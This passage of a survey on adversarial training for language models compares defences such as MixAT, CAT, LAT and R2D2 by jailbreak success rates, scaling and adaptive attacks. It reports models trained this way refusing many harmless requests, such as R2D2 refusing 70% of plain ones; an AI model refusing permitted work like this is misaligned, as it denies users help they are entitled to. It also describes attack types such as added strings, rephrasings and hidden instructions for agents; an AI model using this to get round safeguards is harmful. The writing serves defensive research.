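| LAT, KL version (activations) | 55.4% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 62.5% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
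| LAT, SFT version (activations) | 22.9% | 45.0% | 38.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| Rephrasings only | 56.4% | 97.5% | 94.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 55.8% | 97.5% | 74.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with added strings | 55.9% | 92.5% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on one kind of text attack protects mainly against that kind. R2D2, which trains on strings added to a request, stops every attack of that kind but few rephrasings, and training on rephrasings alone does the reverse. CAT trains on altered embeddings instead of altered text, yet added strings succeeded only 5% of the time, so robustness carries over from embeddings to text. It carries over less well to rephrasings, which change the whole request.

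MixAT trains on a combination of attacks and leaves far fewer weaknesses than any method that trains on one kind. Its 0% attack success rate for rephrasings comes partly from testing against an attack it had trained on, but two other automated rephrasing methods that it had not trained on also failed every time. Adding optimised strings to the training halves the number of attacks that still succeed and takes about eight times as much computation.

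These percentages are multiples of 2.5, which corresponds to 40 harmful requests. MixAT's 15% is therefore six successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. Its lead over CAT's 70% is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 15% and 7.5% could be.

MMLU scores don't show whether a model refuses harmless requests. R2D2 scores almost the same as the model without adversarial training, yet it refuses 70% of plain harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this discrepancy partly to researchers using the chat format (the markers that separate a user's message from the reply) in safety tests but not in tests of usefulness. When both kinds of test used the format, R2D2 often refused harmless requests, such as one for a story. These requests had the same grammatical style as the harmful ones in training, so the model had apparently learned to refuse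 requests written in that style.

MixAT reduces this problem on Zephyr-7B but doesn't remove it. The trained model answers 74% of the alarming-sounding requests, down from 98.8%. Llama3-8B, another open model, answers 98% before training but only 40% after MixAT and 48.4% after CAT. Much of the apparent robustness could therefore come from a greater readiness to refuse anything that sounds suspicious, which is the text equivalent of losing clean accuracy.

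The comparison between methods also depends on who ran the training. On Llama3-8B, for 40% of requests at least one attack succeeded against the weights published by LAT's designers. The figure was 67.5% when *MixAT*'s researchers trained LAT themselves.

### Does a larger model help?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured attack and defence by the computation each used, in models from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Without safety training, whether larger models were more robust depended on the task. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

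At the sizes tested, the attacker had the advantage. When both sides doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. On a spam-filtering task, the attacker could keep her success rate constant while increasing her computation more slowly than the defender did. For example, if her computation had to grow only with the square root of the defender's, a defender who used 16 times as much would force her to use only four times as much.

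This advantage shrank as the models grew, which is the most hopeful result for defenders. It might disappear in much larger models, but only if the trend continues well beyond the sizes tested.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also measures how much computation an attack takes. Comparing Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, it found that larger models took more computation to attack but were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak. Part of the increase comes simply from running a larger model. Each run of the largest takes roughly 14 times as much computation as a run of the smallest, so the same number of attempts takes more computation even if the model is no more resistant. The extra computation protects against an attacker with little hardware, but less against one who can prepare an attack on a small model and transfer it to a larger one.

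### Adaptive attacks and other protections

All the success rates above come from fixed lists of attacks, so they are lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve. Many trained defences still fail against attackers who adapt to them, as happened with image classifiers. Xhonneux and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which adaptive attacks succeeded almost every time on widely used models. Interval bounds and smoothing certificates don't transfer easily to text, because nobody has precisely defined all the rewordings a model should withstand.

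Developers can add protections outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers. *MixAT* describes these as complementary to adversarial training, though they often slow the model down. A filter that is a trained classifier has the same weakness as the classifier Ziegler's contractors attacked, but an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. In the announcement, NIST promises matching mitigations but does not mention adversarial training. For agentic systems, the refusal rate on harmful requests measures only part of the risk, because an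 attacker can also hide instructions in the material the model reads while it works.
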